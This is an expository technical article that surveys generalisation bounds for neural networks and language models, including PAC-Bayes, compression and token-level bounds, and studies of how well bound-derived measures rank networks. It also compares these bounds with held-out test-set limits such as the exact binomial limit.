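Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the noise method on the MNIST digits. They trained an ordinary network with 600 hidden units and about 470,000 weights to tell 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. They then searched for the posterior (a distribution around the trained weights) that gave the lowest bound. Their prior was a distribution centred on the random starting weights. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise without making the network less accurate needs little precision, so the posterior can stay close to the prior.

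The divergence was 5,144, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality about 0.094. The randomised network had a training error of 2.8%, and the bound on its error was 16.1%, compared with about 24% from the square-root version. Its measured error was 3.4%. With random labels the bound rose above 100%, as it should. The bound does not cover the original trained network, which had a measured error of 1.8%.

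Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) proved an error bound for an ImageNet network in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. To reduce the bound's penalty, they removed many of a small network's weights, rounded the rest, and added noise that the network could tolerate. The bound was 96.5%, for a network with a measured error of about 40%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is non-vacuous, but it is hard to think of a decision it could change.

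*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) obtained much tighter bounds for randomised networks by training them to minimise the bound directly. On MNIST, it certified an error of about 1.5%, where the measured error was about 1%, using a prior learned from part of the training data. With a prior chosen without data, the best bound was about 22%.

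In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) used compression to lower the data-free bound to 11.6%. They let training move the weights only along a limited number of random directions, then rounded and encoded the coordinates. The same method gave bounds of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. For comparison, the small Inception network in the random-label experiment had a measured error of 14% on CIFAR-10.

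A bound on a randomised network's error also gives a bound for a majority vote among many networks drawn from the same distribution over weights. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the probability is on networks that are wrong, so the vote's true error is at most twice the randomised network's. For Dziugaite and Roy's network, that gives a bound of about 32%. There is no such rule for a single network with the average weights, which is what an engineer would normally deploy.

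### Language models and bits per token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits. The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. Bounds of this kind therefore apply to a smoothed model, which mixes a small probability for every token into its predictions.

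*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) counts documents as examples, because tokens in the same document are not independent but documents may be. For a heavily compressed version of the 124-million-weight GPT-2, it gives an upper bound on loss of about 12 bits per token. An ordinary GPT-2 of that size has a loss of roughly 4 bits per token on similar text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. It says that this approach requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely harms its performance.

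Later in 2024, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues found a way to increase the sample size from the number of documents to the number of tokens, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. At each position in the training text, they compared the model's actual loss with its average loss if the next token were drawn afresh after the same context. Given the context, this difference averages zero. Azuma's inequality, a counterpart of Hoeffding's for sequences of this kind, therefore limits the total difference even though the tokens depend on one another. They applied the method to LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion weights.

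However, the guarantee also changes to a limit on the average loss on new next tokens after the *contexts in the training data*, and a user's conversation is a new context. Finzi and colleagues bound the same quantity and acknowledge that its relationship to loss on whole new texts still needs to be better understood.

They replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss varies. Their theorem concerns a copy of the model with b bits per weight and smoothed predictions. If the original has N weights, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, then, in nats per token,

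loss of the copy ≤ training loss of the original + c ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + rounding loss.

Here c is (N/D) · b · ln 2, apart from a negligible term, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The rounding loss is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights to b bits. Smoothing adds the term √(2c) to the bound.

Finzi and colleagues use a ratio of weights to tokens of N/D = 1/20, which makes the best use of a given amount of computing. With b = 3 and V = 50,000, c is about 1/9. They calculate the four penalties as 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10 nats, which total about 1.8. With Azuma's inequality, the leading term alone would be about 2.6 nats.

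The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the limit is about 3.8, while guessing gives about 11. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45, and 11 nats to choosing among the whole vocabulary. The limit is far better than chance but far worse than the model's measured performance. The experiments used Pythia models, a public family with public training data, at 4 bits per weight. At that precision the vocabulary and smoothing terms alone come to about 2 nats.

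A rounded model is less of a compromise than a model compressed a hundredfold, because people do deploy models with 4-bit weights. However, Finzi and colleagues left out the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, because it failed to round properly. The choice of loss is a bigger obstacle. The bank cannot work out from a limit in nats per token how often a model will misjudge an email, because no general formula converts one into the other.

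### Paying only for the change

Most developers adapt a finished model. If that model is independent of the new data, it can be part of the prior, and the file needs to record only what changed.

The smallest change is a prompt, the written instruction that comes before the input. Akinwande and colleagues (2023) used a language model's probability for a piece of text as the prior over prompts, so the divergence for one chosen prompt is the negative logarithm of that probability. Their bounds were within a few points of the measured error for image classification on ImageNet, where data are plentiful. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) built on this work, seeking bounds for prompts tuned on few examples.

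They searched for prompts that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech, evaluating each on at most 160 comments. For the prior, they gave the language model a sentence saying that the next text was a prompt for detecting hate speech, which made short, obvious prompts much more likely. Their best limit on the error, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a measured error of 11.2%. Searching for accuracy alone gave a 30-word prompt with a lower training error, but a higher measured error (14.1%) and a limit of 163%.

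This bound applies to exactly what a developer would deploy, an unaltered model with the chosen prompt, and it limits the plain error rate. However, a bound of 46.8% is of little use for a yes-or-no question, since always giving the more common answer is wrong at most half the time. The bound may also be invalid, because the search tested promising prompts on more comments than unpromising ones, while the theorem assumes the number of examples is fixed beforehand.

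Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) get much closer to a usable figure in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In this kind of training, a language model writes answers to prompts, a program checks each answer, and the model is adjusted to make answers that pass more likely. The program might compare a number with the known solution or run the model's code against tests. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with 4 billion weights, and certified its accuracy after training.

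They first had to deal with luck in the answers. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The same probabilities result if one divides each token's score by the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice is), adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, and takes the token with the highest total. The answer then depends only on the prompt, the random numbers and the changes to the model, and neither the prompts nor the random numbers depend on the changes. This allowed Zhu and colleagues to apply Hoeffding's inequality to both. For n training prompts and k answers to each, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all possible changes at once,

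true accuracy ≥ accuracy on the training prompts − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound places no restriction on how training arrives at the final change, only on the size of the file that records it. Zhu and colleagues made use of this in three steps:

1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, with an adapter (a set of added weights, while the original ones stay fixed) that was far too large to certify.
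2. They trained a student with a tiny adapter to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided a training signal at every token. Without the teacher, the same tiny adapter gave limits that were 15 points worse on average.
3. They rounded every number in the student's adapter to one of five values.

The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Its adapter has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all.

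Zhu and colleagues report in their appendix that the file is 7,726 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. Of these, 7,642 encode the numbers, at about 1.9 bits each, 80 record the five values, and 4 account for having tried ten options for how many values to use. This size is consistent with the published penalty of 7–8 points for generalising from the 456,285 mathematics training prompts to new ones, since solving the formula for C gives roughly 6,400 to 8,400 bits.

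The table shows the sizes from the appendix for all four domains and the penalties the formula gives at δ = 0.05. The last column adds an eighth of the penalty for new prompts, to account for sampling 64 answers per prompt, and 2.2 points for measuring accuracy on only 4,096 of the prompts.

| Domain | Training prompts | Adapter, in bits | Penalty for new prompts, in points | All penalties, in points |
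|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The totals agree with the gap of 6–11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the student's accuracy and its certified minimum. Their text also gives a penalty of 7–8 points for new prompts in programming and general knowledge, but this figure doesn't match the file sizes in their appendix. The adapters for these two domains need fewer bits because over 80% of their numbers rounded to the same value near zero.

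In every domain, the certified minimum was 9 to 51 percentage points higher than the original model's measured accuracy. The largest gain was in database queries, where the original model was right only about 5% of the time. A query counts only if the model puts it between particular tags, so part of that gain may come from learning the format.

The bound covers the student, including its random token sampling, and the loss measures only whether the answer is right. A developer could deploy the student as it is, but imitation and rounding make it 6–11 points less accurate than the teacher in every domain except database queries. A developer who deployed the teacher instead would have no certificate for it.

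The certificates are valid only if the original model is independent of the prompts, an assumption that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss. They treat that model as a prior fixed in advance, so its 4 billion weights add nothing to the file. However, the mathematics problems come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 dates from February 2026. If its developers trained it on some of those problems, the prior was not fixed before the data, and the stated 95% confidence does not follow. A company that adapts a public model to its own unpublished records would not have this problem.

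Compressing the adapter may also have been unnecessary. A training run had 200 steps of 64 prompts, so it used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics problems. Nearly all the rest could have served as test data.

### Leaving the network as it is

When the certified model is an altered copy of the deployed network, its bound can still be extended to the original. The original's true error is at most the copy's true error plus the share of inputs on which the two give different answers. A developer can estimate that share from fresh, unlabelled inputs. This works well if the copy is nearly as good as the original. If compression has made the copy much worse, the two will disagree often, and the original's bound will be of little use.

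*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* claims to make this step unnecessary. The method divides the space of images into 200 regions without using the training set, then counts the training images in each. The penalty is calculated from those counts. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, the largest with 645 million weights, the paper reports upper limits on error between 40% and 56% with the simplest division. Dividing the space by grouping separate images lowers these limits by about 10 percentage points. The measured errors were between 12% and 30%.

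The theorem behind these results cannot be right as stated. The counts depend on the images, not the network, so under the simplest division the limit for each of the 30 networks is its training error plus 36.65 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels. The formula would give that network a limit of about 41%, but no network can have a true error below 99.9% on random labels from 1,000 classes. The theorem should cover this case, because it assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss, and both assumptions hold for random labels.

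The proof probably fails at a step that treats the trained network as fixed in advance, then averages over the networks that training might have returned. But once we know which network training returned, the training examples are no longer independent draws. Until someone repairs the proof or adds an assumption that rules out memorising, the bounds in this paper should not count as proved.

### Bounds as explanations

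Some researchers develop bounds for understanding rather than deployment. Finzi and colleagues, for example, describe their focus as "high-level understanding rather than algorithmic intervention". They want to know why language models keep improving when developers increase the number of weights and training tokens together. For that to continue, the generalisation gap has to shrink at least as fast as the training loss approaches its floor, and they look in the terms of their bound for a reason why it would.

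With 20 tokens per weight, c stays the same as models grow. Over the Pythia models, the variation in loss fell towards a floor of 0.27, roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the rounding loss shrank too. Both changes tighten the bound for larger models, but these terms contribute only a fraction of a nat. The vocabulary and smoothing terms make up most of the penalty, and they do not shrink at a fixed number of bits per weight.

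To argue that the bounds should shrink, Finzi and colleagues estimate how much information a model absorbs from its data. A sender could transmit the training text token by token while sender and receiver train identical models. The length of the message in nats would be the sum of the losses during training. If both already had the final model, the length would instead be that model's total loss on the text, so the difference between the two lengths roughly measures the information in the model. In the Pythia models, this difference grew only as the square root of the number of weights. At the sizes they tested, this method still gave worse bounds than counting bits per weight, but they expect it to give better ones starting at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

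The calculation is suggestive but not a proof, because it needs the length of the shortest possible encoding of the text given the final model, which the model's own loss only estimates. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not explain why the models contain so little information. They also say the gap they want to explain is extremely small, yet the penalty in their example is nearly as large as the training loss. The reason the bound on the gap falls may therefore not be the reason the gap itself is small.

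Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, look for the explanation in a model's internal activations instead of its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The active pool is the set of features that appear at least once in a calibration sample. If the pool has P of the dictionary's m features, they measure the model's complexity as P ln(em/P), an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of possible pools of that size.

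GPT-2 and Gemma-2B were tested on 70,000 new sequences of 32 tokens. For GPT-2, the bound was 14.86 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The measured loss contributes 7.35 bits to the bound and the complexity term 6.96. Most of the rest comes from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations and from inputs that use features outside the pool. For Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

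The derivation assumes that the language model and the autoencoder were both finished before anyone drew the 70,000 sequences. In the experiment the pool came from separate calibration data too, so nothing was left to choose. Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed model would then have added about 0.08 bits instead of 6.96. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that it would be tighter, but they object that it treats the model as a black box, whereas their bound connects generalisation to sparse internal representations. (Both bounds concern a smoothed model that spreads half of its probability evenly over the vocabulary.)

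Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's own figures do not support that connection. GPT-2's active pool contains 24,390 of the 24,576 features, so it is hardly sparse. Choosing this pool is equivalent to choosing the 186 features to leave out, and counting the ways to do that reduces the complexity term from 7 bits to about 1.5. The formula P ln(em/P) is a poor approximation when the pool size P is close to the dictionary size m, where its value is nearly m. The complexity term therefore mostly measures the dictionary's size, which was chosen by whoever trained the autoencoder. Gemma-2B's value of P ln(em/P) was smaller than GPT-2's largely because its dictionary had 16,384 features. When they replaced English text with random tokens, which no model can predict, GPT-2's complexity term went from 6.96 to 6.95 bits.

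## Can a bound tell an engineer which model or training choice is better?

A bound too loose to certify a network could still help an engineer choose between two networks, if the one with the lower bound usually made fewer errors on new data. Researchers have tested this on thousands of image classifiers. Some quantities taken from bounds pick the better network more often than chance, others tend to favour the worse one, and none works in every setting. Engineers ordinarily compare models on a validation set instead, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training.

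### How researchers test a ranking

They train many networks with varied settings and calculate a measure for each one, usually from its weights and training data. They then check whether the measure puts the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps, which they estimate from test data. (A "measure" may be a bound, a bound without its constants, or a quantity that was never part of a bound.)

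The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the measure and the gap put the pair in the same order and −1 if they don't, and τ is the average over all pairs. Here is a made-up example with four networks.

| Network | Bound on error | True gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300% | 8 |
| B | 400% | 12 |
| C | 500% | 10 |
| D | 700% | 15 |

Of the six pairs, only B and C are in the wrong order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. All four bounds are vacuous, yet an engineer who picked the network with the lowest bound would get the best one. If there are no ties, a measure orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly, so a τ of 0 is no better than random guessing.

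### Ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and the choice of optimiser. Three values for each setting gave 2,187 networks to train on CIFAR-10. Repeat runs and a second data set, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They then calculated more than 40 generalisation measures.

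A fairly good τ can be misleading. Depth affected the gap so strongly that a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ for networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this stricter score.

| Measure | τ, all networks | Average τ, one setting changed |
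|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| True gap plus random noise of 5 points | 0.44 | 0.26 |

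Sharpness is how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%. The best measure scales the change to the size of each weight. It is one term from a bound, and the complete bound did no better than the original sharpness bound. The path norm is the product of the squared weights along each route from input to output, summed over all routes.

The spectral-norm bound put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation was negative for all seven settings. It did worst on depth. Deeper networks had smaller gaps, but each extra layer multiplies the bound by another norm. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also reduced the gap while the norms grew. An engineer who followed this bound would have chosen shallow networks without dropout, which were among the worst available.

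The last two rows of the table allow a rough comparison with a validation set. If a network is wrong on 20% of new images, an error estimate from 400 labelled images is typically off by 2 percentage points, and one from 64 images by 5. Across all the networks, the best of the 40 measures did only slightly better than 64 validation images would. When a single setting changed, it did about as well as 400 images, which is less than 1% of CIFAR-10's training set. A real validation set would probably do better than these estimates suggest, because every network is tested on the same images, so some of the sampling error cancels out when networks are compared.

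Jiang and colleagues also listed the usual advice for each setting, such as using more dropout or a deeper network. Following this advice requires no calculation and gives an average τ of 0.59 over the seven settings, slightly better than the best measure's 0.52.

### What an average hides

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* scores each measure by its worst case because a low average error can be misleading. If a measure were always right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about a tenth, its average error would be 10%, but an engineer considering the tenth kind would get the wrong answer every time.

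In that study, each comparison changed one setting, such as going from two layers to three, and held the others fixed. The researchers trained ten networks with each value of the setting, which gave 100 pairs, and recorded how often the measure got the direction of change wrong. They discarded comparisons in which the gap changed by less than the noise in their estimates. This left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width, because making these networks wider hardly changed their gaps.

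Each of the 24 measures was wrong for every pair in at least one comparison. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some norm-based ones rose with more data in shallow, narrow networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure predicted the effect of going from three layers to four, but was wrong for every pair when going from four to five.

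Judging a measure by its worst case is reasonable for a scientific theory but harsh for practical advice, since an engineer might be glad of a measure that was right nine times in ten. But nobody knows beforehand which comparisons a measure will get wrong, and these vary between studies. On CIFAR-10, no measure tested here was much better than chance on average at predicting the effect of depth, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. Most of their networks used dropout, and the networks here did not. To learn whether a measure works for her own kind of network, an engineer would have to test it against labelled data kept out of training, which she could have used to choose the network directly.

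### The prediction competition

In 2020 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a contest to find better measures. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned a number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organisers judged the programs on four collections of networks that entrants never saw.

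The score is the percentage of uncertainty that a measure removes about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap. The organisers calculated it several times, treating different settings, such as learning rate and depth, as known each time. They kept the lowest result so that merely detecting a setting would not raise a measure's score. A measure that orders 87% of pairs correctly scores about 44, and one that orders 68% correctly scores between 9 and 10.

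Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which they expressly did not offer as a bound. It multiplies two quantities:

- how widely a network's internal activations scatter within each class, relative to the distance between classes;
- the network's error on new images made by blending two training images with the same label.

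The blending helps to expose memorised labels. If one of the two images has a wrong label, the network will probably misclassify the blend.

The winning entry scored 44.0 on networks trained to recognise flowers, 25.9 on CIFAR-10, 12.6 on pets and 9.2 on clothing. It scored zero on another collection of CIFAR-10 networks, which the organisers had published for practice. The classical measures did badly on the two practice collections. VC dimension scored zero on both, and the product of spectral norms, adjusted for the classification margin, scored 1.5 and 5.1.

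The second half of the winning entry works much like a validation set with synthetic examples. It needs no extra labels. The organisers gave this as one reason for wanting such measures, since setting scarce data aside to choose a model leaves less for training. But a measure that scores 44 on one collection and nothing on another is a risky replacement for a validation set.

### Small changes to training

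Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether measures remain stable when a change in training barely affects the network's performance. Their main example is the path norm, which had done fairly well in the study of 2,187 networks. They trained ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing using either stochastic gradient descent with momentum or Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started near 100,000 on small training sets and fell steadily as the data grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and both rose and fell as the data grew. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth brought it back above 100,000. The test error hardly changed, so at the same learning rate the two optimisers produced networks that were about equally good but whose path norms differed by a factor of about a million.

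The path norm also depended on when training stopped. After the network had fitted every training image, the norm kept falling slowly under stochastic gradient descent and kept rising under Adam. Training for longer could therefore make the measure look better or worse without changing the error much.

This is partly because many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten does not change the network's answers. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules, one with a fixed learning rate and one with an exponentially increasing rate and adjusted weight decay, produce networks with identical answers at every step but weights of very different sizes. A measure based on the raw size of the weights will rank one of these networks above the other, even though their answers are identical.

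PAC-Bayes measures were steadier, but one of the best regarded gave almost the same values for MNIST digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds that Lotfi and her co-authors published in 2022. The penalty for the compressed network's file size barely depended on the data set or the number of examples. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, so the bound largely reflects how much compression damaged the network.

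Optimisers affect how well networks generalise, so some researchers would object that measures ought to respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree, and criticise only large changes in a measure when the error stays the same. That seems fair, though their main experiments use one architecture, and Louis helped to develop the bound they present as a better example. Their study, like the earlier ones, tested image classifiers, so none of these results shows how well the measures would rank language models.

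### Seven requirements

That bound comes from *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, in which Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven things a good prediction of error should do. They add that how much each one matters depends on the decision. For example, an engineer deciding how much data to collect needs a bound that tracks how error falls with more data, but one choosing an architecture needs a bound that ranks architectures correctly.

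Their own bound uses the probability, P, that a network with random weights happens to fit the whole training set. Many random networks fit a simple pattern, and very few fit random labels. To get a PAC-Bayes bound from this, take the posterior to be the prior restricted to the networks that fit. The divergence is then ln(1/P) and the empirical error is zero, so the inequality for n examples becomes

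−ln(1 − true error) ≤ ( ln(1/P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

If one random network in e^500 fits 10,000 examples, the bound on error is about 5%. The published version, the marginal-likelihood bound, has a slightly different form. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested it on 19 architectures and five image datasets.

The table compares it with three other families and a validation set. Its column follows the verdicts of Valle-Pérez and Louis themselves.

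| Requirement | VC dimension | Spectral norms | PAC-Bayes with noisy weights | Marginal likelihood | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher for harder data | No | Unclear | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Right trend with more data | Yes, slowly | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks architectures | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, except for width | Yes |
| Ranks training methods | No | Rarely | Often | No | Yes |
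| Close to the true error | No | No | If training aimed for it | Fairly | Yes |
| Cheap to compute | Yes | Yes | No | Not settled | Yes |
| Proved | Yes | Yes | For the randomised network | Not settled | Yes |

The marginal-likelihood bound can't compare optimisers because it doesn't depend on the trained network. For the same reason, its value doesn't vary between training runs on the same data, and it could in principle help someone choose an architecture before training anything. In practice P, the probability that a random network fits the training data, is far too small to measure by sampling, so researchers estimate it from a mathematical model of extremely wide networks. The estimate can miss any benefit a real network gets from learning its own features, and the bound applies to a random network that fits the data, not the one an engineer would deploy.

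Engineers must train a network before they can assess it with a validation set. The spectral, path-norm and sharpness measures also need trained weights, so they don't save any training. Sharpness takes more work than a validation test, because measuring it requires a search for the most damaging change to each network's weights.

### Training with a bound

A bound can also serve as the quantity that training minimises. In the PAC-Bayes case the two parts are the randomised network's training error and its divergence from the prior. If prior and posterior are both Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, centred on w₀ and w, the divergence is

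KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ².

When w₀ is zero, this is weight decay. The theorem fixes the penalty's strength relative to the training error, whereas an engineer would normally try several strengths and compare them on a validation set. A loose bound tends to penalise too heavily, which may be one reason Dziugaite and Roy's certified network made more errors than the ordinary one they started from. Learning the prior from part of the training data, as Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and their co-authors did, reduces the penalty.

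Some of the ideas behind bounds have been more useful than the bounds themselves. Zhang and Louis note that training methods that seek flat regions, where small changes to the weights do little harm, typically improve accuracy. Limiting how strongly layers amplify changes in the input also often helps, although the spectral-norm bound, which rests on the same idea, ranks networks backwards. Penalising a quantity can improve a network even if that quantity is a poor guide to which of two differently trained networks is better.

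Jiang and colleagues warn that adding a measure to the training objective may fail to improve generalisation because it makes training harder, or because the optimiser already keeps the measure low. The failure would then be weak evidence about whether the measure is connected to generalisation.

Compression bounds likewise suggest looking for networks that stay accurate when their weights are rounded, or that fit in a small file. An adapter as small as the one Zhu, Alur and Kang certified would be useful to anyone storing thousands of them, but an engineer would need labelled data from the intended use to judge whether the smaller size justifies the lost accuracy.

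Bounds have the best chance of beating a validation set when labels are very scarce. Madras, Safyan and Zhang searched for prompts to detect hate speech, and the prompt chosen by the bound had a measured error about 3 points lower than the one chosen by accuracy alone. With so few labelled comments, an estimated error is typically off by about 2.5 points, so accuracy on those comments could hardly show which prompt was better. Using the bound favoured the prompt to which the language model had assigned a higher probability in advance, which in this case was the better one. But this is only one pair of prompts, and choosing the shorter one would have given the same result.

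## What does a held-out test set give that a training-based bound does not?

A test-set bound covers the network that will be deployed, whatever its size, but the developer has to keep some labelled examples out of training. This does little harm to training when there are thousands of labels to spare, but a good deal when there are only fifty, which is when the case for training-based bounds is strongest.

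### The exact limit

Hoeffding's inequality gave the bank a limit of 5.2% for a filter that got 400 of 10,000 emails wrong. The bank can get a lower limit from the same emails without new assumptions.

If a fixed filter has true error p, each test email is like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability p. The number of mistakes in n emails follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of k mistakes or fewer is

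F(k, n, p) = sum over j = 0, 1, …, k of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j emails from n. This probability falls as p rises. After seeing k mistakes, the bank rules out every p that would have made so good a result less likely than δ. The upper limit is the largest p that remains:

true error ≤ the largest p for which F(k, n, p) ≥ δ.

The limit fails only if the bank has ruled out the true p, which happens only when the sample has so few errors that, under the true p, the probability of that many or fewer is below δ. Clopper and Pearson published intervals of this kind in 1934. Statistical software computes the limit as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where k is the number of errors in n test cases.

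The size of the network drops out because the filter enters the calculation only through p.

The table gives the bank's limits at δ = 0.05. For the tuned threshold, each of the 200 candidates gets a failure allowance of δ/200, as before. The Chernoff limit is the largest true error for which kl(empirical error ‖ true error) is at most ln(1/δ)/n.

| Method | Filter fixed in advance, 400 errors | Best of 200 thresholds, 400 errors |
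|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Chernoff | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Exact binomial | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The tuned threshold failed the bank's 5.5% rule under Hoeffding's inequality, and the bank seemed to need 8,400 more emails to fix this. The threshold passes under the exact limit with the emails the bank already has.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for the most variable case, an error rate near 50%. Measured error on 10,000 emails typically differs from the true error by half a percentage point if the true error is 50%, but by only a fifth of a point if it is 4%. The advantage of the exact limit shrinks as errors become more common. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the example of a classifier that makes 38 errors on 100 test examples. At 90% confidence, the true error is between 26% and 50% by Hoeffding's inequality,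 and between 30% and 47% by the exact calculation.

Langford wanted researchers to report exact limits instead of the usual interval of two standard deviations on either side of the measured error. That interval has zero width when a classifier makes no mistakes, so ten correct answers out of ten would imply a true error rate of exactly zero. The exact limit applies only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. The Chernoff limit still holds for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1.

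### One language model, two certificates

A test set could give better certificates than those Zhu, Alur and Kang calculated for a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The penalties in their certificates, mostly for the length of the adapter's description, came to 6–11 points. Compression had already lowered the student model's accuracy by a similar amount in three of the four domains.

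Suppose the researchers had instead kept 4,096 prompts out of training, less than 1% of the prompts in each domain. For each prompt, the share of correct answers among 64 attempts is a number between 0 and 1, and its expected value is the model's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a penalty of 1.9 points at δ = 0.05. This certificate would have applied directly to the teacher, without the student, the rounding or the code for the adapter.

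Zhu and colleagues' bound was looser by more than that, 2.2 points, just because they measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 training prompts instead of all of them.

In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues give a theorem for labelled prompts from another distribution. If the model was chosen independently of those prompts, the compression penalty disappears, leaving only a Hoeffding term. They used the theorem to test each student on the other three domains. All twelve limits were non-vacuous, and nine were above the original model's measured accuracy. The theorem also holds when the new distribution is the same as the training distribution, so it would have covered held-out prompts from the students' own domains.

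However, a test set would not have removed the doubt about whether the original model had already seen these public problems, because it may have seen the held-out prompts too.

### When labels are too scarce to set aside

With only 60 labelled examples, holding out half may leave too few to train a good model, while a test set of six gives almost no information about its error. Cross-validation, which trains and tests repeatedly on different splits, is the usual compromise, but in 2005 Langford knew of only weak general guarantees for it. PAC-Bayes bounds look more attractive here because they can use every example both to train the model and to bound its error.

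Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, under conditions that strongly favoured PAC-Bayes. They created classification problems with one input number and 30 to 60 examples each. They used meta-learning, which trains a system over many such problems, to find the priors, learning algorithms and form of bound that gave the lowest guaranteed error. They optimised the test-set approach in the same way.

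PAC-Bayes was competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound, but the exact binomial test-set bound still gave better guarantees. Foong and colleagues report that the test-set approach also gave better guarantees in Langford's earlier comparison, which used data sets of about 145 examples.

They also proved a result that helps explain this. No bound from the standard PAC-Bayes proof can, on average, be tighter than

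kl(empirical error ‖ true error) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

If training leaves the posterior Q equal to the prior P, the divergence is zero and this bound becomes the Chernoff test-set limit, which is already looser than the exact test-set limit.

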